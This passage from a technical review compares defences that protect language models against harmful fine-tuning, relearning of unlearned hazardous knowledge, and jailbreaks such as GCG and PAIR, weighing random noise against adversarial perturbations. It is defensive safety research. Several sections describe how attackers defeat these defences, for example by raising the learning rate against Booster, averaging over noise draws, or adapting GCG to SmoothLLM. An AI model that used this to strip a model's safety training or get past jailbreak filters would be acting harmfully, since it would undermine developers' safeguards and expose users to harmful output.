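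The sizes in the table aren't comparable either, because the noise figures give the variance of each entry and the gradient figures give the length of the whole vector. If the noise went into the hidden states at all 32 layers, each token had 131,072 perturbed entries. A variance of 0.001 would then give a length of about 11 for a single token, longer than the largest gradient-based perturbation. In that case, the results would fit the geometric argument, because noise longer than a damaging gradient step did almost nothing. If the noise went into the weights or their gradients, the table can't show how much direction matters at a given size.

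Vaccine's advantage may also have little to do with harmful customer data. When the customer's data were clean, the harmful score was 48.6% after plain training and 42.4% after Vaccine. With 20% harmful data, the scores rose to 60.0% and 56.6%, so the harmful examples did slightly more damage to the Vaccine model. The perturbations seem to have made the model somewhat safer from the start, but not harder to corrupt.

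### Booster

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulated the attack more directly. During safety training, their method takes a small step in the direction that harmful fine-tuning would move the weights, and penalises how much the model learns from that step. Write $L_{\text{safe}}$ for the loss on refusals and $L_{\text{harm}}$ for the loss on harmful answers. Booster minimises

$$L_{\text{safe}}(w) + \lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(w) - L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(w-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(w)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

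where $w$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ is the length of the simulated step and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. For a small step, the expression in square brackets is about $\alpha\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}\|$. Training therefore flattens the slope that an attacker would have to follow.

Random noise can't simply replace this step. Averaging the expression in brackets over random directions cancels the slope and leaves $-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the harmful loss. Minimising that would increase the curvature without directly changing the slope.

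Booster's results also depend heavily on the simulated step. Without it, the harmful score was 31.8%. A step of length 0.01 reduced the score to 4.7%, but a step of length 0.5 raised it to 72.4%. When the step was computed from 50 harmful examples, the score was 5.1%, but with only 5 it was 65.9%, about twice as high as with no defence. A step in a poorly estimated direction may be worse than no step, although training repeatedly on so few examples could have caused other problems.

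### How the defences did in a later test

In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) retested Vaccine and Booster while developing their own defence. The table compares harmful scores for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on SST-2 data with 10% harmful examples. The first three rows come from the Booster experiments.

| Fine-tuning attack | Plain safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
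| 500 examples | 13.6% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 examples | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 2,500 examples | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,000 examples, test by Wang and colleagues | 55.5% | 53.8% | 49.5% |

More fine-tuning data removed most of Vaccine's advantage and weakened Booster. In the later test, by Wang and colleagues, Booster cut the harmful score by only 11%, compared with 75% in the original experiment with the same number of fine-tuning examples. Wang and colleagues had doubled the learning rate for the customer's fine-tuning and given Booster 1,000 harmful examples instead of 5,000. The learning rate is more likely to be the cause, because Booster had originally worked with as few as 50 harmful examples. If so, an attacker could remove most of Booster's protection just by raising the learning rate.

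Vaccine's results also varied by benchmark. When the customer's task was the GSM8K maths test, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 45.8% to 25.4% but also lowered accuracy from 16.2% to 13.5%. When the task was AlpacaEval, it raised the harmful score from 23.1% to 34.7%. On AdvBench, a different set of harmful requests, the score rose from 17.7% to 49.6%.

Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but one of them was also the first author of the Vaccine and Booster papers, so they had little reason to make the older methods look bad. The shared author also means this isn't an independent replication. The Booster paper cites work in which two other defences applied before fine-tuning, TAR and RepNoise, also failed under some attacks.

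### Panacea and noise after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the weights after the customer's fine-tuning, to test whether random damage removes harmful behaviour before it removes useful skills. This isn't random-noise training, because no training follows the noise.

The noise made the model less harmful, and more noise had a larger effect, but accuracy fell too. As in the Vaccine experiment, the model became harmless because it was no longer useful. At the highest noise level, 0.1, accuracy dropped to 0.7%, while the ordinary fine-tuned model scored about 16% on GSM8K, the dataset the experiments used by default.

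Panacea replaces the noise with a perturbation that targets harmful behaviour. It looks for a change to the weights that raises the loss on harmful answers as much as possible, while the model learns the customer's task:

$$\min_w\; L_{\text{task}}(w) - \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(w+\delta)-L_{\text{harm}}(w)\big]$$

The approximate solution to the inner problem is again a single gradient step, $\delta = \epsilon\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}}/\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}\|$. Adversarial training normally discards its perturbations after each update, but Panacea adds the last one to the finished model.

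The table shows how much that last perturbation contributes when the customer's task is GSM8K and 10% of the data is harmful.

| Model | Harmful score without it | Harmful score with it | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.3% | 20.1% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | 39.6% | 10.7% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 14.1% | 5.2% | 65.7% | 65.4% |

Averaged over five proportions of harmful data from 0% to 20%, Panacea had a harmful score of 19.1%, compared with 40.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. On SST-2, its perturbation lowered the harmful score from 56.1% to 32.2% and reduced accuracy by 1.5 points. Without the perturbation, Llama's harmful score was almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning (45.8%), so nearly all of the benefit came from the perturbation.

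Changing the weights in a chosen direction can therefore remove much of the harmful behaviour with few side effects, while adding random noise apparently can't. However, the perturbations being compared differ in size. If the noise level is a standard deviation and the noise was added to all 6.7 billion weights, even the weakest noise, 0.001, had a length of about 82. The longest optimised perturbation that Wang and colleagues tried had a length of 5. Random noise that short would probably have had no effect, so the advantage of choosing the direction is probably larger than the results suggest.

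Panacea works only if the company controls the last step before the model is deployed. It offers no protection when an attacker has the weights and can keep training. Raising the penalty strength $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced Llama's harmful score to 5.3% but nearly halved its accuracy, to 8.7%.

### Worst-case and random weight noise in unlearning

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison of noise and search for this threat. It tests a plain arm, a random-noise arm and a worst-case arm against several attacks. The worst-case arm uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), described earlier as a way to improve accuracy on new data.

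Write $L_f$ for the forget loss, which is low when the model fails to reproduce the dangerous material, and $L_r$ for the loss on ordinary text. A relearning attack moves the weights in a direction that raises $L_f$. SAM prepares for this by solving

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)$$

By the same argument as for Vaccine, the worst small perturbation is $\delta = \epsilon\,\nabla L_f/\|\nabla L_f\|$. Substituting it gives

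$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L_f(\theta+\delta) \approx L_f(\theta) + \epsilon\|\nabla L_f(\theta)\|$$

The random-noise arm averages over Gaussian perturbations of the weights instead. As with noise in hidden states, this leaves only the total curvature:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,L_f(\theta+\delta) \approx L_f(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

SAM directly reduces the slope that an attacker would climb. Noise reduces how quickly the slope changes as the weights move, averaged over all directions. Fan and colleagues call their noise method randomized smoothing, but they use noise only in training, and the finished model runs once on each input.

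They applied both methods to NPO, the unlearning method described earlier, using Zephyr-7B and text about biological weapons. The scores below are the share of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology that the model gets wrong, so higher is better. Guessing among the four options would give 0.75. An epoch is one pass through the attacker's samples. The last column gives the possible range of each recovered share, since rounding could put each score off by up to 0.005.

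| Relearning attack | Plain NPO | Random noise | SAM | Recovered share | Range from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | – | – |
| 20 samples, 1 epoch | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 62% | 54–69% |
| 40 samples, 1 epoch | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 91–110% |
| 60 samples, 1 epoch | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 50% | 38–63% |
| 20 samples, 2 epochs | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 26% | 22–30% |
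| 20 samples, 3 epochs | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 23% | 18–27% |

Random noise improved on plain NPO against every attack and matched SAM against one. Against attackers who trained for two or three epochs, it provided only about a quarter of SAM's benefit, a difference too large to be explained by rounding.

Variation between runs is harder to judge. Fan and colleagues averaged each attack over five random choices of samples but don't report the spread. They also don't report repeating the unlearning, which could vary as much as the attacks. If the noise arm's score changed by 0.02, the recovered share would change by 25 percentage points for the 60-sample attack and by 9 for the three-epoch attack. The low shares are therefore more reliable than the high ones.

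The attacks with 60 samples for one epoch and 20 samples for three epochs both train the model on 60 examples in total, counting repeats. Plain NPO scored 0.37 against both, and random noise scored 0.41 and 0.42. SAM scored 0.45 against the first attack and 0.59 against the second. The share of SAM's gain that noise recovered fell because SAM did better, while noise scored about the same. SAM may have done better because repeated samples keep pushing the weights in the same few directions, where a low slope helps most, but Fan and colleagues didn't test this.

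### Whether the comparison was fair to noise

Random noise had some advantages here that it lacked in the hidden-layer experiments. Fan and colleagues chose each method's perturbation size by grid search instead of forcing the sizes to match. They also drew three noise vectors for each update, and a single vector might have done worse. If each vector needs its own gradient, noise took three gradients on the forget data per update and SAM took two, so noise did not save computation.

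The noise was probably far longer than SAM's perturbation, which had length 0.01. Random noise of that length, spread over more than 7 billion weights, would have less than one ten-thousandth of the first-order effect of SAM's step, so it could hardly have produced the improvements in the table. The tuning range for both methods was 0.001 to 0.1. If those figures are standard deviations for the noise, even the smallest gives a length of about 85. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether direction matters at a fixed perturbation size, but a good test of whether tuned noise can replace an adversarial search.

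The methods also had similar effects on general ability. MMLU accuracy was 0.44 for plain NPO, 0.42 with SAM and 0.41 with noise, so SAM's greater resistance to relearning didn't come from damaging the model more. SAM can do such damage when its perturbations are too long. In a separate experiment on forgetting the Harry Potter books, raising the length from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the model's score for word-for-word recall after relearning, from 58.4 to 53.0 (the original model scored 99.6). But it also lowered the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep, from 35.5 to 23.9.

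### Other ways to smooth the loss

Fan and colleagues tried three more methods, all intended to make the forget loss change more smoothly as the weights move. The gradient penalty adds $\epsilon\|\nabla L_f\|$ to the forget loss, which is the approximation to SAM derived above. Curvature regularisation penalises how much the gradient changes after a small step along it:

$$L_f(\theta) + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla L_f(\theta+\mu v)-\nabla L_f(\theta)\big\|, \qquad v=\frac{\nabla L_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_f(\theta)\|}$$

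Here $\mu$ is the step length and $\gamma$ is the penalty strength. Weight averaging takes the mean of several checkpoints from late in training.

| Method | MMLU | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, 2 epochs | 20 samples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Curvature regularisation | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
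| Weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

Every method beat plain NPO against every attack. Noise did better than the gradient penalty and curvature regularisation against attacks using 20 or 40 samples for one epoch, but slightly worse against 60. When attacks repeated samples over more than one epoch, noise was at least 0.10 behind both methods, except after three epochs, when it was only 0.01 behind the gradient penalty. Both methods use the gradient's direction, so their results also suggest that the direction matters more against longer attacks.

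The gradient penalty should behave like SAM if the small-step approximation holds, but after three epochs it scored only 0.43, compared with SAM's 0.59. Either the approximation leaves out something important or the penalty's strength was poorly chosen. A low slope at the final weights probably doesn't fully explain SAM's success.

Weight averaging needs no perturbation. Against fine-tuning on 20 samples, it achieved 92% of SAM's gain over plain NPO, more than random noise did, and it kept slightly more general ability. Any method that settles in a smoother region of the loss may therefore provide some of the benefit of noise. However, the paper's equations describe averaging weights from the SAM objective, while its experiments label the method as plain NPO with averaging. If the averaged checkpoints came from SAM, the result includes the benefit of SAM's search for worst-case perturbations.

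### Jailbreaks and later work on SAM

Fan and colleagues also attacked the unlearned models with prompts from an improved version of GCG. Plain NPO lost much of its effect, while the models trained with SAM and with random noise both resisted the attack completely. Random noise therefore recovered 100% of SAM's improvement over plain NPO on this test, but the attack may have been too weak to reveal a difference between the two methods.

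The team also found that, under attack, a model trained with plain NPO gave the first few tokens of its answer almost the same probabilities as the original model did, so a jailbreak could get a dangerous answer started. Smoothing the loss moved those early probabilities further from the original model's. Weight noise thus protected against a change to the prompt, even though training never perturbed the prompt or the hidden states directly.

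The effect of noise on relearning depends heavily on where the noise is added. Random Noise Augmentation, which adds noise to the training target, made unlearned models relearn faster, whereas Fan and colleagues slowed relearning by adding noise to the weights.

SAM's benefit depends on the unlearning method. With 20 relearning samples, it raised the score from 0.45 to 0.65 for GradDiff, but only from 0.39 to 0.42 for RMU. Fan and colleagues point out that RMU changes just three layers, while an attacker can change them all. They did not test random noise with either method, so the recovered shares apply only to NPO.

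*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies the same worst-case approach to models that describe images. Its method, SARE, trains a model to stop mentioning objects that aren't in the picture, while a gradient step pushes the model's weights towards making that mistake. The paper compares SARE with EFUF, an existing unlearning method that uses the same kind of data without perturbations. The table gives the share of captions that mention a nonexistent object.

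| Model | Before unlearning | EFUF | EFUF after relearning | SARE | SARE after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 49.4% | 41.8% | 48.9% | 34.4% | 34.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B | 69.6% | 43.6% | 59.1% | 37.3% | 45.8% |

After relearning on 140 samples, EFUF lost nearly all of its benefit on LLaVA, while SARE lost almost none. SARE was less stable on mPLUG-Owl but still much better than EFUF. After ordinary fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples, the share of faulty captions on LLaVA rose to 37.9% with SARE, compared with 48.2% with EFUF.

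The main experiments didn't test random noise, so they support perturbing the weights but don't show that the perturbation has to follow the gradient. Noise would save very little compute even if it worked equally well, because SARE's extra step made each update only 7% slower than EFUF's. The slowdown is small because SARE trains a small set of added weights and reuses the image features it has already computed.

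## Randomized smoothing: noise in training and again in use

Randomized smoothing adds noise in training and again in use, when the developer runs the model on many noisy copies of each input and takes a vote among the outputs. For classifiers, this gives a provable guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain length. Fan and colleagues' method of adding noise to the weights is also called randomized smoothing, but it has no vote and no such guarantee.

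### How a vote gives a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$. Their smoothed classifier $g$ gives whichever class $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise perturbs the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose $f$ gives its most common answer on a share $p$ of noisy copies, and $p$ is more than half. They proved that no perturbation shorter than

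$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and $R$ is the certified radius. If $f$ agrees with itself on 99% of copies at $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The proof relies on overlap. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the shifted cloud still overlaps the original one. If $f$ almost always gives the same answer in the first cloud, it can't give a different answer too often in the second. The best case for the attacker is a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and even then the original answer keeps a share of

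$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.25 can lower the share from 99% to 91% at worst, and one of length 0.5 can lower it to 63%. At length 0.58, the share can fall to 50%, and the vote can change.

Ford and colleagues used this formula to estimate the distance to a flat boundary. A flat boundary is the worst case for the smoothed classifier, so the true distance is at least $R$.

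The guarantee comes entirely from the vote, so it holds however the developer trained $f$, and $f$ alone has no guarantee. Noise training still matters because the radius is large only if $f$ gives the same answer on nearly all noisy copies. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a typical noise vector for an ImageNet image is about 97 units long, and ordinary training doesn't include images that noisy. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained $f$ on noisy images. Certified accuracy fell when the training noise differed from the noise in the vote, especially when the training noise was weaker.

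Smoothing doesn't always make a classifier more robust. If the base classifier $f$ is linear and has two classes, the smoothed classifier $g$ gives the same answers as $f$, and the certified radius is the distance from the input to the decision boundary of $f$.

### The price of a certificate

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the code estimates it from samples. In the main experiments, it used 100 noisy copies to identify the most common class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit on $p$, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds.

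Using fewer copies shrinks the radius. If 99 out of 100 copies agree, the lower limit on $p$ is only about 91%, and the radius in the example falls from 0.58 to 0.34. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

Answering without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could make the classifier decline often by pushing votes towards a tie.

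With $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed classifier labeled 67% of ImageNet images correctly, and for 49% it was provably correct under any perturbation up to length 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, these figures fell to 44% and 38%, but the classifier was still provably correct on 12% of images under any perturbation up to length 3. A perturbation of length 1 can change 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

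The noise is far longer than the perturbations it protects against, about 170 times the certified radius in the 99% example. The same $\sqrt{d}$ gap makes matched-size noise very weak in training, and here the developer makes up for the gap by using much longer noise.

### What a worst-case search adds to noise

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, kept the vote and the certificate but changed the training. Their method draws $m$ noise vectors $\eta_i$ for each training image $x$. It then searches for the perturbation that most reduces the average probability $F_y$ of the correct class across the noisy copies:

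$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} \; -\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m F_y(x+\delta+\eta_i)\Big)$$

Finally, it trains the network on the perturbed image with the same noise vectors added. This method and Cohen and colleagues' method both train on noise, so comparing them shows the effect of the search. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier provably classifies correctly at each radius.

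| Dataset | Radius | Noise training | Noise and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 7% | 18% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 29% | 38% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| ImageNet | 3.5 | 9% | 17% |

The search helped at every radius, with the greatest relative benefit at the largest radii. It slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The ImageNet model with the best result at radius 1.5 classified 54.6% of these images correctly, compared with 57.2% for the noise-trained model.

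The table somewhat exaggerates the benefit because it reports the best model at each radius, and Salman and colleagues had hundreds of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models to choose from but only four noise-trained ones. But selection can't explain the whole difference. In one set of eight adversarially trained models ($\sigma = 0.25$, two search steps, one noise vector per image), every model beat the noise-trained one at radius 0.5, with certified accuracies of 45% to 53% against 43%. One of the models that reached 53% had an ordinary accuracy of 74%, almost the same as the noise-trained model's 75%.

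Salman and colleagues got lower certified accuracy when they searched for perturbations that fooled $f$ alone rather than the smoothed classifier, even if they added noise to the perturbed images before training on them.

More data helped mainly at small radii. Pre-training on ImageNet and adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised the best CIFAR-10 result at radius 0.25 from 73% to 81%. At radius 1, the best result was 37% with the extra data and 38% without it.

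This is unusually strong evidence that a worst-case search can add something to noise, because a weak attack can't inflate certified accuracy. The certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, whether or not anyone has found it. Most jailbreak experiments instead rely on attack success rates, which can make a model look safer than it is if the attack is weak. However, this evidence comes from image classifiers, and the certificate is hard to extend to chat models.

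### Why text is harder

The certified radius is a distance between two inputs of the same size. An attacker who appends a string to a prompt adds new embeddings instead of moving the existing ones, so no radius covers the attack.

Guaranteeing protection against even a single replaced word requires a lot of noise. If the new word's embedding is a distance $D$ from the old one, the radius must be at least $D$. With 100,000 copies, the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$, so $\sigma$ must be at least $D/3.8$. Even at that minimum, the noise on each token is about $17D$ long for embeddings with 4,096 entries. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, all about $D$ apart, roughly 900 of them will typically be closer to the noisy embedding than the correct one. The model could hardly read such a prompt, let alone respond the same way to nearly every noisy copy.

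Votes are also harder to count with a chat model than with an image classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels. A chat model can phrase a refusal in many ways, so the developer has to sort the answers into a few categories, such as harmful and harmless, or hold a separate vote on each token.

Text classifiers do have fixed labels, and they can use random edits instead of Gaussian noise. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms, and RanMASK hides random words. Both can certify that a limited number of word replacements won't change the label, although SAFER requires knowing which synonyms an attacker might use. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that each method took about 23 times as long as an unprotected model to classify the IMDB test set.

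### SmoothLLM: random typing errors

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted smoothing to chat models by adding random typing errors. The method needs no training:

1. The code makes $N$ copies of the user's prompt and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random.
2. The model answers every copy, and a separate judge decides whether each answer is harmful.
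3. The code takes a majority vote on harmfulness and returns one of the answers that agree with it.

SmoothLLM works well against GCG because the strings that GCG finds tend to fail when a few characters change. Without a defence, they succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, an open chat model, and about half the time on Llama-2. With more than six copies of the prompt and random character swaps, SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. Even two copies, with 10% of characters swapped, reduced the rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama-2.

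Robey and colleagues also derived a certificate. They assume that the attack string stops working as soon as at least $k$ of its characters change. From $k$ and the lengths of the string and the prompt, they calculate the chance $a$ that one noisy copy defeats the attack. The chance that the vote defeats it is then

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}a^t(1-a)^{N-t}$$

With 10 copies, the result is 99.4% when $a$ is 0.8, 83% when $a$ is 0.6 and 37% when $a$ is 0.4. Voting therefore makes the defence more reliable only if the typing errors usually defeat the attack.

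SmoothLLM's certificate is much weaker than the one for image classifiers. With an image classifier, the defender can measure the certified radius before any attack, and the certificate covers every perturbation within that radius. The SmoothLLM formula applies only to strings that are as fragile as it assumes. It doesn't cover a string that an attacker has chosen to survive random character changes, or a persuasive request in ordinary English. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, which writes fluent prompts. It halved the attack's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

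Robey and colleagues discuss another method, by Kumar and colleagues, that provides a certificate without random noise. A filter checks substrings of the prompt for harmful requests. If the attacker has only appended a string, one of these substrings is the original request, so the filter catches the attack whenever it would have caught the request alone. The number of checks grows with the length of the prompt.

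Typing errors also make the model less useful. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy, Llama-2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues propose a variant that avoids this loss by returning the answer to the original prompt unless nearly all the answers to the noisy copies are harmful. As they describe it, though, the variant would also return the harmful answer to a GCG prompt when the answers to its noisy copies are harmless, so it is unclear why they found it about as robust as the original method.

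*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) changes the prompt in ways that preserve its meaning, instead of adding typing errors, and trains a policy to choose among these changes. It reports that the method balances robustness and usefulness better than other defences on three models. But the method needs a language model to rewrite the prompts, and an attacker might be able to manipulate that model too.

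### RESTA: noise on embeddings

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) returned to continuous noise. Its method, RESTA, makes 10 copies of the prompt and adds random noise to the embeddings of the user's text in each. The model chooses a next token for each copy, and the most common choice is added to the answer and to all 10 copies. After 20 tokens the noise stops, and the model continues from the original prompt and the tokens chosen so far. Hase and colleagues reason that if an answer begins with a refusal, the model will usually continue to refuse.

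Stopping early saves a lot of compute. A 150-token answer takes 10 × 20 + 130, or 330, token predictions, compared with 150 for an unprotected model and 1,500 for SmoothLLM with 10 copies. These counts exclude the work of reading the prompts.

The table compares the two defences on Vicuna-13B. AlpacaEval and IFEval measure how well the model follows harmless instructions.

| Attack | Defence | Attack success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
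|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 94% | 61.5% | 47% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8% | 24% |
| GCG | RESTA, less noise | 9% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| GCG | RESTA, more noise | 2% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| PAIR | None | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| PAIR | RESTA, less noise | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| PAIR | RESTA, more noise | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| Random search | None | 96% | 61.5% | 47% |
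| Random search | SmoothLLM | 68% | 27.8% | 24% |
| Random search | RESTA | 44% | 59.2% | 34.8% |

RESTA kept the model much more useful than SmoothLLM did and was usually more robust. To find out why, Hase and colleagues combined RESTA's token-by-token vote with random typing errors. Against this hybrid, 44% of GCG attacks and 73% of random-search attacks succeeded, so the embedding noise seems to matter too, not just the new voting method.

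The amount of noise needed also depended on its type. Ordinary Gaussian noise blocked more GCG attacks as $\sigma$ rose from 0.01 to 0.04. Noise that only lengthened or shortened each embedding needed a $\sigma$ of 0.2 to 1.2 to do the same. These values aren't directly comparable, because the Gaussian noise acts in all 5,120 dimensions of a Vicuna-13B embedding and the other noise acts in only one. The Gaussian noise vectors were about 0.7 to 2.9 long and the one-dimensional ones about 0.2 to 1.2, so the one-dimensional noise had the same effect with a shorter vector.

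The comparison favours RESTA in some respects. Hase and colleagues varied RESTA's noise type or strength by attack, but a developer has to choose one setting for all attacks. They ran SmoothLLM at a single default setting that changes 10% of characters, although its creators consider the loss of quality manageable only up to about 5%. RESTA has no robustness certificate.

GCG is a poor test for either defence. Hase and colleagues found that a simple filter for improbable text, which uses no noisy copies, caught every GCG prompt and rejected fewer than 1% of harmless ones. The same filter was nearly useless against the other attacks. Results against random search vary between tests. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM reduced the success of random search to nearly zero, but the 68% in the table comes from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

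### Attacks that average over the noise

A defence that adds noise when the model is in use can seem stronger than it is. A gradient attack uses gradients to find changes to the input that make the model more likely to fail. If the model draws new noise at every step, each gradient is correct only for that draw, and successive steps partly cancel out. The attack then fails because its gradients are unreliable, even though the model may still be easy to fool. Researchers call this gradient masking. Noise used only in training doesn't cause this problem, because the attacker can compute exact gradients for the finished model.

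The remedy is to average over many draws of the noise. Salman and colleagues attacked the noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers this way. With one noise vector per step, their attack was weaker than an ordinary attack that ignored the noise. It grew stronger as they added vectors, up to about 128.

The attacker also has to average the model's probabilities over the noisy copies, rather than its losses. Cohen and colleagues had suggested maximising the average loss, but this did not work well. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 90% on one of two copies and 1% on the other. Lowering the 1% to 0.01% doubles the average loss, from 2.4 to 4.7, without changing either vote. Salman and colleagues average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. In this example, their loss rises only from 0.79 to 0.80, so the search favours changes that affect the vote.

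AdvFooler, proposed by Hoang and colleagues, confuses attackers by adding Gaussian noise to a text classifier's hidden states. It uses no vote and no special training. The attacks in their tests remove or hide one word at a time to measure how much the model's confidence drops, then replace the words that matter most. The noise makes these measurements unreliable.

On IMDB, AdvFooler raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 11.9% to 49.1%, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.2 points and running time rose by under 3%. FreeLB, which trains with an inner search, reached 28.9%. Using both gave 50.3%, hardly better than AdvFooler alone. On AG News, a set of news articles, each method alone scored about 50%, and the two together scored 63.2%.

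These results don't show that noise made the classifier harder to fool, because the attacks took each noisy score at face value. By the small-noise argument that Hoang and colleagues use, each score equals the true score plus a random error with variance

$$\nu\big(\|\nabla g_y(h)\|^2+\|\nabla g_y(\tilde h)\|^2\big)$$

where $\nu$ is the variance of the noise, $g_y$ is the model's score for the correct label, and $h$ and $\tilde h$ are the hidden states before and after the attacker changes the word. (The paper omits the squares.) Repeating each query 16 times and averaging would cut the typical error to a quarter. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker would recover nearly the original scores, and that they did not test one.

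Robey and colleagues adapted an attack to SmoothLLM. The defence's random edits and vote have no usable gradient, so they built a differentiable substitute, ran GCG on that, and tried the resulting strings on the real defence. The strings worked no better than those made for an undefended model. This is some evidence of robustness, but its strength depends on how closely the substitute resembles the defence. An attacker could instead score each candidate string by its average success over 10 randomly altered prompts. GCG normally takes about 256,000 queries to produce a string, so this would take about 2.6 million, which requires a lot of computation but is possible for someone with a copy of the model.

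Hase and colleagues tested RESTA only on ready-made prompts from JailbreakBench, so its robustness to attacks adapted to it is unknown. There is reason for caution, because Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues both note that stronger attacks eventually broke most image-classifier defences without proven robustness. Adaptive attacks also beat the prompt-injection defence that Chen and colleagues set out to improve.

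## What the comparisons show about how the defences work

Training under perturbations could make a model look more robust for at least five reasons: general smoothing, protection of a few sensitive directions, extra training data, damage to the model, and weak tests. Each would lead to a different result when random noise replaces adversarial training's inner search. Several can apply to the same defence, and their relative importance seems to differ between threats.

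### What each explanation predicts

Under the smoothing explanation, training with any perturbation makes the model less sensitive to changes in its hidden states or weights. This works only if the sensitivity that attackers exploit is spread over a large share of all directions. Random noise would then reach the sensitive directions about as well as an adversarial search does, and noise of a well-chosen size should recover most of the gain from adversarial training.

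Alternatively, the search may protect a few sensitive directions, such as the refusal direction, that noise barely disturbs. When $k$ of $d$ directions matter, noise has to be $\sqrt{d/k}$ times longer than a worst-case perturbation to do equal damage, so the result depends on how much noise the model can tolerate. In the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly all of its general ability under random vectors three quarters as long as a typical hidden state $h$. If that is close to the limit, noise can replace a worst-case perturbation no longer than about

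$$0.75\,\|h\|\,\sqrt{k/d}$$

For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, this length is 1.2% of the hidden state's length if one direction matters, 9% if 64 do, and 38% if 1,024 do. Noise should do worse than any search that uses perturbations longer than this. These figures are rough, because training under noise could raise the model's tolerance.

If the refusal examples or the extra training steps do the work, plain fine-tuning should already match both noise and adversarial training.

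Training with perturbations may reduce harmful answers by making the model worse at answering or more likely to refuse. If so, useful answers should also become less common, and equally useful models should be equally easy to attack, whether they were trained with random noise, adversarial perturbations or neither.

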